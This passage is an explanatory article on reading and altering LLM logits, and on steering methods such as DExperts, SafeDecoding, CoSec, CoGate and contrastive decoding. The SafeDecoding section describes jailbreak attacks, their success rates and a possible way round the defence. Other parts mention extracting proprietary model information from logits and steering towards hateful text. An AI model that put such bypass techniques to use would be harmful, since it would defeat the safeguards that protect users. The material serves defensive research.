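# Logit access and logit steering in large language models

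## What logits are and how a user can read or change them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. A short routine turns these scores into probabilities, picks a word or fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. This routine runs outside the network, so anyone who controls it can change the text without retraining the model, by altering the scores before each pick. This is called logit steering. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of ways to improve a model's output, describes it as a trade-off that gives fine control without changing the model's parameters but requires extra computation during generation.

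How much a user can read or change a model's logits depends mostly on where the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are publicly available) can read and change its logits freely. A customer who uses a model through an API, the interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's machines, can do only what the provider allows. Providers sometimes return a few probabilities or let customers make particular words more or less likely, but often they return only the text.

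### The decoding loop

Decoding is the production of text from a model's scores, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, a word or part of a word. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A tokenizer splits the text so far into tokens from a fixed vocabulary.
2. The network condenses the whole sequence into one list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The product, z = Wh, holds one logit per token. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, put the vocabularies of OpenAI's models at over 100,000 tokens, so each turn yields that many logits.
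3. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.
4. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, or just takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding).
5. The new token joins the end of the text, and the loop starts again unless the token is the special one that marks the end of the answer.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Changing one early token therefore shifts all the logits that follow.

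A model assigns logits to tokens, which do not always match whole words. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Hello wor", which the tokenizer of the open model OLMo 2 splits into "Hello" and " wor". The 1-billion-parameter version of the model gives "ld", the continuation a person would expect, a probability of about 0.0005, because its training text always contained " world" as a single token. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03.

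The softmax formula, with z_i for the logit of token i, is:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

T is the temperature, which the user can usually set. At T = 1 the formula uses the logits as they are. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the leading tokens, while a higher one flattens the distribution. Temperature is therefore a crude way to change the logits, since it divides all of them by the same number. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation algorithms, groups temperature with methods that reweight a model's scores using a second model, because they all take a next-token distribution and return an altered one.

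### A worked example

For example, a vocabulary of four tokens might have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives the probabilities. We then add 2 to the logit of the third token, C, and recompute the probabilities.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
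| A | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.41 |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.02 |

C went from unlikely to tied for most likely. Its odds against all the other tokens rose from 1:10.48 to 7.39:10.48, a factor of 7.39, or e². In general, adding b to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^b. The other tokens' probabilities all fall by the same factor, so A remains 2.72 times as likely as B.

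How much a given b changes a token's probability depends on the probability the token started with. Adding 2 to A instead would have raised its probability from 0.64 to 0.93, while a token with a one in a million chance would rise to only about seven in a million. This is why OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, warns that the exact effect of a bias varies by model. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a bias of 100 multiplies them by about 10 to the power of 43, which in practice forces the token.

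The effect of a bias also depends on the temperature, T. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, adds any bias before dividing by the temperature, so the factor becomes e^(b/T). At T = 0.5, a bias of 2 multiplies the odds by about 55. Greedy decoding is even more sensitive to small changes in bias. In the example, a bias of 1.9 on C would change nothing, since A would still have the highest logit, but a bias of 2.1 would make C the output every time.

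### Reading probabilities and changing them

*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "read access" to the logits from "write access". A service can grant either without the other. A user with only read access can see that C had a 9% chance but can't change it. Write access alone lets a user add 2 to C's logit without seeing its original value.

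Even when a user has both, the returned numbers may not reflect the change. By default, vLLM records the probabilities before it applies any bias, so in the example it would report a probability of 0.09 for C but sample C 41% of the time. The OpenAI interface that *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes computed its reported figures after adding the bias.

Services usually report log probabilities, or logprobs: the natural logarithm of each token's probability, taken at temperature 1. Since softmax divides by a sum, the logarithm turns into a subtraction:

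```
logprob_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

The second term is the same for every token. In the example it is 2.44, so the logprobs are −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44, with the same gaps between them as the logits. Logits of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would give the same logprobs, because a factor of e^100 would appear in both the numerator and denominator of softmax and cancel. Someone who sees only logprobs therefore knows the logits up to one unknown constant, shared by all tokens at that step. In Finlayson and colleagues' geometric description, all sets of logits on the same diagonal line give the same probability distribution.

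Steering methods defined in terms of logits work just as well on logprobs, provided the user has logprobs for all the tokens that matter. If a user adds a signal to the logprobs instead of the logits, the missing constant shifts every token's total by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The same holds for a method that adds one model's logprobs to a second model's and subtracts a third's, because the three models' constants combine into one.

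Logprob readings are also slightly noisy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the logprobs varied around their averages. They attribute such variation to the other requests a server handles in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software.

### Levels of access

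Between the bare text and the parameters themselves lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Level | What the user gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The finished answer | Prompting, and estimating probabilities by asking the same thing many times |
| Logprob of the chosen token | One number for each token of the answer | Seeing how likely each token was when the sampler drew it |
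| Top-k logprobs | The k likeliest tokens at each position, often 5 to 20, with their logprobs | Comparing the leading alternatives, and steering slowly by drawing the tokens oneself |
| Logit bias | A fixed number to add to the logits of chosen tokens | Making those tokens likelier or rarer, by the same amount at every step |
| Full logits, with custom code at every step | The whole list of logits before each draw | Any logit steering, including with helper models or rules that depend on the text so far |
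| The weights | The model's parameters | All of the above, plus retraining and study of the network's internal states |

Estimating a token probability of 0.03 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 3,000 samples if the user can see only the generated text. A service that reports logprobs gives the probability in one request, provided the token is among those it lists. OpenAI lists at most 20 tokens per position, and if the chosen token is outside the top 20, it reports a placeholder value of −9999 instead of the real logprob.

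Some services offer logit bias or logprobs but not both, so logit bias is not strictly a higher level of access than the logprob levels. Many services offer neither. Chauvin and colleagues got logprobs from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers.

People who write about outside checks on AI companies use a coarser scale. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs, and white-box access covers the weights and everything else inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) both place logprobs in between, as grey-box access, along with a partial view of the network's internal activity.

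Most steering research assumes that the user can run custom code at every step, which gives complete control of the output. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a guide for its model-serving software, includes a test that makes a model answer "Hello world!" whatever the prompt. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, such code loads only when the server starts. A customer can pass settings to code that is already loaded but cannot add new code with a request, so in practice only whoever runs the model has this level of access.

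### What steering from outside requires

To steer a model that somebody else runs, a user needs a signal at every step about which next tokens are better. The simplest signal is a fixed list of words to favour. A second model can supply a richer signal by scoring the whole vocabulary based on the text so far. A judgement of a completed answer, such as a reader's rating, can't guide token choices until somebody turns it into a prediction about unfinished text.

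Even with good signals, the loop can produce a wrong answer, because it picks each token before the later ones exist. Geng and colleagues describe a model that has to name the museum that houses the Mona Lisa, using only names from a catalogue that includes "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay". The model starts with "Musée", as the beginning of "Musée du Louvre", but that name isn't permitted, so it ends up with "Musée d'Orsay", which is permitted but wrong. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers at once, helps. With two candidates instead of one, the F1 score of Llama 2 13B (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 32.5 to 37.7 on one of their datasets.

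The user also has to apply the signal before the sampler picks a token. Logit bias allows this, but the biases stay the same for the entire answer. To vary them, the user must request one token, compute new biases, send back the lengthened text and request the next. Geng and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive" because the total cost grows with the square of the answer's length. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the requests add up to about 625,000 input tokens, against 1,000 for a single ordinary request. Caching of repeated prompts, which OpenAI now offers, may reduce the cost, but the user still has to make 500 requests. In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also reported that OpenAI limited each request to 300 biased tokens.

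A user can also steer the output with top-k logprobs. The user requests one token with its logprobs, ignores the server's choice, adds the steering signal to the listed values, samples a token locally and sends the extended text back. This takes as many requests as before, works only if the service will continue a partial answer, and can only produce tokens on the list.

Tests that Geng and colleagues reported in early 2024 give some idea of how much full logit access helped. Models had to extract facts from text using only names from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations. On one dataset, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, scored an F1 of 29.4 unaided and 55.8 when code restricted every token to those that fit the catalogue. GPT-4, a much stronger model that could not be constrained this way, scored 45.2 unaided and 52.4 when a small local model rewrote its answers under the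 same constraint. On a second dataset, unaided GPT-4 scored slightly higher than constrained Llama 2 70B, at 43.6 against 42.3. The task suits this constraint unusually well because a name outside the catalogue is always an error, so the gain would probably be smaller on open-ended writing.

Steering with a second model also requires the two vocabularies to match, because two lists of logits can be meaningfully added only if the same position in both stands for the same token. Models from different developers mostly split text differently. A method by Hayase and colleagues removes this requirement. It lists the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, groups them by the next byte (for English, roughly the next letter), and sums the probabilities in each group. This gives each model a distribution over the same small set of bytes, so the two can be combined with ordinary arithmetic.

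The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with the difference between an instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B and the same model before that training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama alone scored 55.3% and the small trained model 51.9%, while the steered Llama scored 76.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows instructions, steering raised Llama's score from 0.88 to 33.5, the same as the small trained model's. Because an English token averages about four and a half characters, writing byte by byte takes several times as many steps as writing token by token. The method also needs both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so a list of the top 20 is not enough.

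## Steering with a model of wanted text and a model of unwanted text: DExperts

The signal that raised Llama's mathematics score was a difference between the logits of two small models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, set out an early method of this kind. DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", steers a base model with two helper models. The expert has learned from text with a wanted property, such as civility, and the anti-expert from text with the opposite property. At each step all three models process the text so far and compute logits for the next token, which the method combines:

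```
z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)
```

Here z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. The steering strength, α, sets how much the expert and anti-expert change the base model's logits, and at α = 0 they have no effect. A negative α swaps their roles and steers towards the unwanted text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such a method to generate hateful text automatically.

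Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule has a second form:

```
P_new ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α
```

The sign ∝ means that the products must be divided by their sum so that they add up to one. A token is likely if the base model and the expert both give it a high probability and the anti-expert gives it a low one.

### A two-token example

Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, can come next, and that the base model gives each a 50% probability. The expert gives both a logit of 0. The anti-expert, trained on toxic comments, gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 0. If α is 2, A's logit changes by 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 and B's doesn't change. The odds of A against B fall from 1:1 to 0.135:1, so A's probability drops to about 12%.

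The product form gives the same answer. The expert assigns A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the anti-expert assigns them 0.73 and 0.27, so the ratios are 0.68 for A and 1.86 for B. Squaring the ratios and multiplying by the base model's 0.5 gives 0.23 for A and 1.73 for B. Dividing 0.23 by the total gives A a probability of 12%.

A logit bias of −2 on A would have had the same effect at this step, but the helpers compute a new adjustment for every token from the text so far. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The likely next words include "her" and "his", and only "her" leads towards violence. A list of banned words could not reasonably include "her", but a model trained on toxic text gives it a higher probability in this context.

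The example also shows why the method uses two helpers. Suppose A is common in online comments, toxic or not. Two helpers trained on comments would both give it an extra logit of 1, so the difference would be zero and A would stay at 50%. The expert cancels whatever the anti-expert has learned about comments in general.

### Discarding unlikely tokens first

Because the rule uses the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, it can promote tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model, 1 in 1,000 under the expert and 1 in 100,000 under the anti-expert. The ratio is 100, so with α = 2 the rule multiplies the token's weight by 10,000. If the expert and anti-expert give every other token about the same probability, this token's final probability is about one half.

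Liu and colleagues therefore discard unlikely tokens before they mix in the helpers. In their experiments, they kept the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the base model's probability and set the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The helpers can then reorder the tokens in this set but cannot bring back one from outside it, even when every token in the set leads to unwanted text. Contrastive decoding, a later method, uses a similar cut-off called a plausibility threshold.

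### The toxicity experiment

The main test used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Liu and colleagues made the helpers by training GPT-2 models of three sizes on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic.

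The researchers then took 10,000 harmless sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, with α at 2. Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier, scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The main measure was the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model, here GPT-2 XL, assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values mean more natural text.

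Several other steering methods were published around the same time as DExperts. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a small classifier to shift the model's internal activations before each token, which requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a small model that can imitate both wanted and unwanted text. For each possible next token, it used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text with that token added is of the wanted kind. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the wanted property, and used the predictions to reweight the 200 most likely next tokens.

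Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with PPLM, GeDi, and a GPT-2 model they had trained further on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
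| Further training on non-toxic web pages | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

With large helpers, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 0.520 to 0.128, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Small helpers, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity just as much but made the text less fluent. The toxicity figures look high because each covers 25 tries. If all the openings were equally risky, 0.520 would mean that about 3% of single continuations were toxic, and 0.128 would mean about 0.5%.

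Most of the benefit came from the contrast between the helpers. The large expert was trained only on comments that nobody found toxic, but when it generated continuations by itself, the chance of a toxic one was still 0.464.

The anti-expert did much better on its own. In that version the base model takes the expert's place, and the formula becomes (1 + α)z − αz⁻. The chance of toxicity fell to 0.191, below that of every earlier method in the comparison, but perplexity doubled to 52 and the continuations became less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this decline in quality to a weaker contrast between the two models. One possible mechanism follows from the formula. With α = 2, it triples the base model's logits and subtracts twice the anti-expert's. Where the anti-expert's logits are nearly equal, the result is close to the base model at a temperature of one third, which heavily favours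 the most likely tokens.

A second experiment, on sentiment, showed more clearly what the expert adds. The researchers trained the helpers on fewer than 5,000 movie reviews each and chose 2,500 openings for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations had been negative. With both helpers and α = 3.2, 36% of the continuations were positive. With only an anti-expert trained on negative reviews, and α = 2, 4% were positive, so steering away from negative text evidently gives the model little guidance on how to write positive text.

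The helpers needed little training data. Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with helpers trained on 40,960 tokens each, which for the anti-expert meant about 650 toxic comments. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and the steered model was about as non-toxic as one steered with GeDi. More data improved the results further. Someone with an unusual definition of harmful language could therefore build a custom anti-expert from a few hundred examples.

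Human raters confirmed the direction of the effect. The researchers used 120 of the openings to set up 960 comparisons between a DExperts continuation and one from GPT-2 or a rival method, and three people judged each comparison. The raters found the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. That margin looks modest next to a fourfold drop because the raters compared single continuations, most of which were harmless under either method.

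The human check matters because the automated classifier has known biases. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers of this kind overestimated toxicity in text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. A steering method may therefore score well partly by avoiding those topics and ways of writing.

### Steering GPT-3 through an API

DExperts uses only the base model's outputs, so Liu and colleagues could also test it on Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could not download but could query through OpenAI's API. The API returned the top 100 logprobs at each position, and they added the helpers' signal to those. They could reuse the same GPT-2 helpers because GPT-3 used the same vocabulary.

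The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same drop as for GPT-2. This was early evidence that partial access is enough for steering. Leaving out the other roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary hardly mattered, since DExperts discards unlikely tokens anyway. Krause and colleagues had also released code for guiding GPT-3 with GeDi through the same API. OpenAI now lists at most 20 tokens, which would leave the helper models fewer alternatives to promote.

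Newer tests show that a pair of helper models is not always the best source of a steering signal. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) compared DExperts with a method that replaces the helper models with a fixed table of token scores. They calculated the scores from how often each token occurs in texts with and without a property, such as politeness. At each step, the method takes the base model's most likely tokens, picks those with the highest scores and adds a constant to their logits.

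When the table was used to steer Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the texts had the intended level of politeness, compared with 69% for DExperts and 57% for a plain instruction in the prompt. DExperts had the lowest perplexity of the three. For reading level, the table reached 85%, while DExperts got 35%, about what guessing among three levels would give. Reading level depends largely on which words a text uses, so simple counts suit it well. On toxicity, the table scored 78% and DExperts 77%.

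### Steering only the first tokens: SafeDecoding

Today's chatbots rarely insult people unprompted, and much of the work on their safety concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) examined the next-token probabilities of Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, during such an attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely first word, but words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", were still among the top candidates. A small change to the probabilities of the opening words could therefore make the model refuse.

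To get an expert for this, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests and had the model itself answer them. GPT-4 picked out the answers that were proper refusals, and the researchers trained a copy of the model on those. The defence then works as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The method takes each model's k likeliest tokens, and raises k until the two lists share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
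3. Each candidate gets the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is its probability under the original model and p′ under the expert, with α = 3.
4. The highest-scoring token becomes the next word of the answer.
5. After two tokens, the expert drops out and the original model continues alone.

For example, suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" a probability of 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.70. The score for "Sure" is 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.30, and the score for "I" is 0.05 + 3 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 2.00, so the answer starts with "I". On a harmless question, the two models give mostly similar probabilities, so the difference is close to zero and the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

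The formula resembles that of DExperts, with the original model as its own anti-expert, but it mixes probabilities instead of logits. This difference affects rare tokens most. With α = 3, if the expert raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the token's score here goes up by only 0.03. In the logit version, the same change would multiply the token's weight by a million.

Steering only two tokens relies on an earlier finding that a jailbreak usually succeeds once the model has begun its answer by agreeing. It also keeps the defence fast. DExperts took two to three and a half times as long as plain GPT-2 because the helpers ran at every step, while SafeDecoding added 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

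Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time against an undefended Vicuna, and 0% to 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. Against Llama 2 7B, whose developers had trained it more carefully to refuse, they succeeded at most 32% of the time without SafeDecoding and at most 4% with it. SafeDecoding made the models only slightly less useful. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions graded from 1 to 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

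The success rates can miss successful attacks, because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the response contained a stock refusal phrase. They report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied, and a search for refusal phrases would record those responses as safe. Their other measure, a harm rating by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, doesn't depend on set phrases, and it fell too. For the DeepInception attack on Vicuna, it dropped from 3.62 to 1.08, so most of the improvement was probably real.

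Refusing and then complying is an expected failure for a method that stops steering after two tokens. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to cause this, for instance by asking the model to begin with an apology. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks and suggested randomly varying α and the number of steered tokens.

### Steering towards secure code: CoSec

Unlike a refusal, which depends on the first few words, a security flaw can enter a program at any line. For instance, a model may write code that pastes a visitor's username straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type in commands of their own. Code models learn such flaws from the public code they train on. *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed running a small security model alongside a larger code model at every step.

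They trained the security model on 710 pairs of functions, each pair showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. The training rewarded the model for predicting the tokens that the fix had changed, and kept it close to its original behaviour on the others. For the CodeGen family, the security model had 350 million parameters and the largest base model had 6.1 billion.

CoSec doesn't add logits together. At each step the security model draws a token, and the method compares the two models' probabilities for it. With B for the base model's probability and S for the security model's, it keeps the token if

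```
B / S > 0.3
```

Otherwise it discards the token and the base model samples one instead. The code therefore comes from the security model except where the base model gives a token a much lower probability than the security model does. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 keeps more of the security model's tokens. For CodeGen 2.7B, 76% of the programs were secure at a threshold of 0.1 and 60% at 0.9, while the share that worked correctly was higher at 0.9.

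This rule uses the base model only to get the probability of one proposed token and sometimes to sample a new one. Li and colleagues designed it with closed models in mind but tested it on models that anyone can download. They measured security with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, and correctness with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The figures below are for a temperature of 0.4.

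| Base model | Secure programs, before and after | Problems solved at first try, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 56.0% → 66.1% | 12.9% → 10.1% |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 68.2% → 72.9% | 17.7% → 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 71.7% → 74.9% | 43.7% → 38.5% |

Security improved in all three cases, but first-try correctness fell by an eighth to a quarter. With 100 tries per problem, the losses mostly disappeared, and DeepSeek-Coder improved from 80.7% to 85.1%.

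Results were also uneven on types of vulnerability that the security model was not trained on. For CodeGen 2.7B, the share of secure programs rose from 39% to 62% on unsafe handling of stored data, but fell from 70% to 48% on wrongly set access permissions. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) still calls CoSec the state of the art among such methods, but notes that it depends on how capable the security model is and how well it generalizes.

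### When the expert is unsure: CoGate

In *CoGATE* (July 2026), Hu, Luo and colleagues argued that methods of this family share a flaw. DExperts, FUDGE and CoSec all steer by a difference or ratio between models, which doesn't show whether the expert is confident, meaning that it puts most of its probability on one or a few tokens. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.8 and another model gives it 0.4, the ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 when the expert spreads its probability over so many tokens that this one gets only 0.0002, and the other model gives it 0.0001.

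In CoSec the problem is worse, because the rule is more likely to keep a token when the security model is less confident in it. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.01. If the security model gives it 0.9, the ratio is about 0.01 and the method discards the token. If the security model gives it only 0.02 but happens to draw it, the ratio is 0.5 and the method keeps it.

Hu and colleagues prove that for a given base probability, lowering the expert's probability for its own proposal can only make acceptance easier. They also work out the extreme case, in which the expert spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Its proposal is then a random draw with no information about security. With 50,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.00002, so the method accepts any proposed token to which the base model gives more than 0.3 times that, or 0.000006.

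When the base model is confident, few tokens pass even that low threshold, which limits the damage. But if the base model is unsure too, many tokens pass and the output becomes close to random. Hu and colleagues expect this to happen mostly in unfamiliar code, where security advice would be most useful.

Their remedy, CoGate, checks the expert's confidence before using its proposal. If the confidence is below a threshold, τ, the base model chooses the token alone. If it is above, the method continues as before. They tried two measures of confidence. One is simply the probability of the expert's likeliest token. The other uses entropy, which measures how evenly the expert spreads its probability:

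```
confidence = 1 − H / log V
```

H is the entropy of the expert's distribution and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. The two measures can disagree. For example, when two tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the top probability is low, but the entropy measure still reflects that the expert has narrowed the choice to two. Both measures use logits the expert has already computed, so the check adds almost no computation.

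The researchers compared CoGate with CoSec+, a 2025 version of CoSec with a better-trained expert. Their most demanding test, CWEval, counts a program as a success only if it works and avoids the vulnerability being tested. It covers vulnerabilities that were absent from the expert's training data. The table gives the percentage of successes when the model has ten tries.

| Base model | Unsteered | CoSec+ | CoGate, top probability | CoGate, entropy |
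|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 27.5 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder 1B | 27.9 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder 7B | 29.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, where the entropy version scored 12.6 percentage points above CoSec+. On four of the other five models, the improvement was between 2 and 3 points. When Qwen2.5-Coder had only one try, it scored 16.4% with CoSec+ and 19.8% with the entropy version, so about four in five first attempts still produced code that didn't work, wasn't secure, or both.

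Tests at different temperatures support the explanation. A higher temperature flattens the expert's distribution and should make an unchecked expert more harmful. On DeepSeek-Coder, the entropy version led CoSec+ by 1.7 points at a temperature of 0.4 and by 9.1 points at 1.0, where CoSec+ fell below the unsteered model (24.6 against 26.4).

On StarCoder 7B, a threshold τ of around 0.5 to 0.7 worked best. At 0.1 the expert's interventions did more harm than good on average, and above 0.9 the expert almost never intervened. Hu and colleagues set τ separately for each family of models, using a held-out part of CWEval, so a developer with a new model would need similar test data to tune τ.

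An expert's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether it is right, since a model can assign high probability to a bad pattern it has learned. On an older test, which covers vulnerabilities from the expert's own training data, the entropy version usually beat CoSec+. But on StarCoder 1B, only 37.7% of its programs were secure, compared with 56.4% for CoSec+ and 40.9% without steering.

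## Contrasting a large model with a small one: contrastive decoding

DExperts and CoSec both depend on helper models that somebody has to train first. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, avoided this by using a smaller model from the same family as the anti-expert. They reasoned that when language models write badly, by repeating themselves, drifting off topic or producing something bland, small models do it more often than large ones. The best tokens should then be those that get a much higher probability from the large model than from the small one. The method scores each token by this difference:

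```
score = log p_large − log p_small
```

Contrastive decoding picks the highest-scoring token among those whose probability under the large model is at least c times that of the model's top token. Li and colleagues set c, the plausibility threshold, to 0.1.

In a test on Wikipedia text, GPT-style models gave repetitive text an average log probability of −0.79 per token and human-written text −3.20, which is why a search for the most probable text ends in repetition. The contrastive score reverses the order, giving repetitive text 0.21 and human text 0.62. Text randomly sampled from a model scored 0.59, nearly as much as human text, so the score seems better at detecting repetition than incoherence.

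### Why the method needs a threshold

Suppose that three tokens have the following probabilities.

| Token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Without a threshold, C scores highest. The same problem led Liu and colleagues to discard unlikely tokens in DExperts. With c = 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.06, a tenth of A's, which eliminates C and leaves B with the highest score.

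Li and colleagues report a context in which the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The small model gave it a probability almost 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. When the researchers removed the threshold, the output became unreadable and its perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000.

The threshold also helps when both models give the correct token a high probability. After the fragment "unic", for example, both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The two log probabilities nearly cancel, so "orn" scores close to zero, below many bad continuations. The threshold removes those continuations and leaves only "orn", because all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01.

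Because of the threshold, the method can work with partial access to the large model. If the top token has a probability of 0.35 or more and the threshold is 0.1 times that probability, at most 19 tokens can pass, so a list of the 20 most likely tokens would include them all.

### Tests on open-ended writing

Li and colleagues used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-13B as the large models, each paired with the smallest model of its family. The models read the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia page or a story and wrote the next 256 tokens, using beam search with five candidate texts. The researchers let the small model see only the last token of the opening, so that it would be worse at staying on topic and the contrast would favour coherent text.

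The main comparison was with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Human raters preferred the contrastive text 2.6 times as often as the nucleus text for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, raters chose the nucleus text for fluency 49% of the time and the contrastive text 40% of the time.

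Contrastive decoding also scored highest on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. On news, GPT-2 XL scored 0.94 with contrastive decoding, 0.90 with nucleus sampling and 0.14 with greedy decoding.

The text improved as the size gap between the two models grew, up to a point. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was too crude to serve as the small model because its mistakes had little in common with the large model's. The method also failed on summarization. Li and colleagues explain that both models' most likely summaries are already good, so subtracting the small model's scores removes good text as well as bad.

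*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su helped develop. Contrastive search uses only one model. It takes the five or six most likely tokens and picks the one that best balances high probability with low similarity to the tokens already in the text. It measures similarity using the model's internal representations, so it needs more access to the model than contrastive decoding does.

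Four graders compared texts by GPT-2 XL for 150 openings and judged which was more likely to be by a human.

| Type of text | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding | MAUVE, search | MAUVE, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% | 84.1 | 92.2 |
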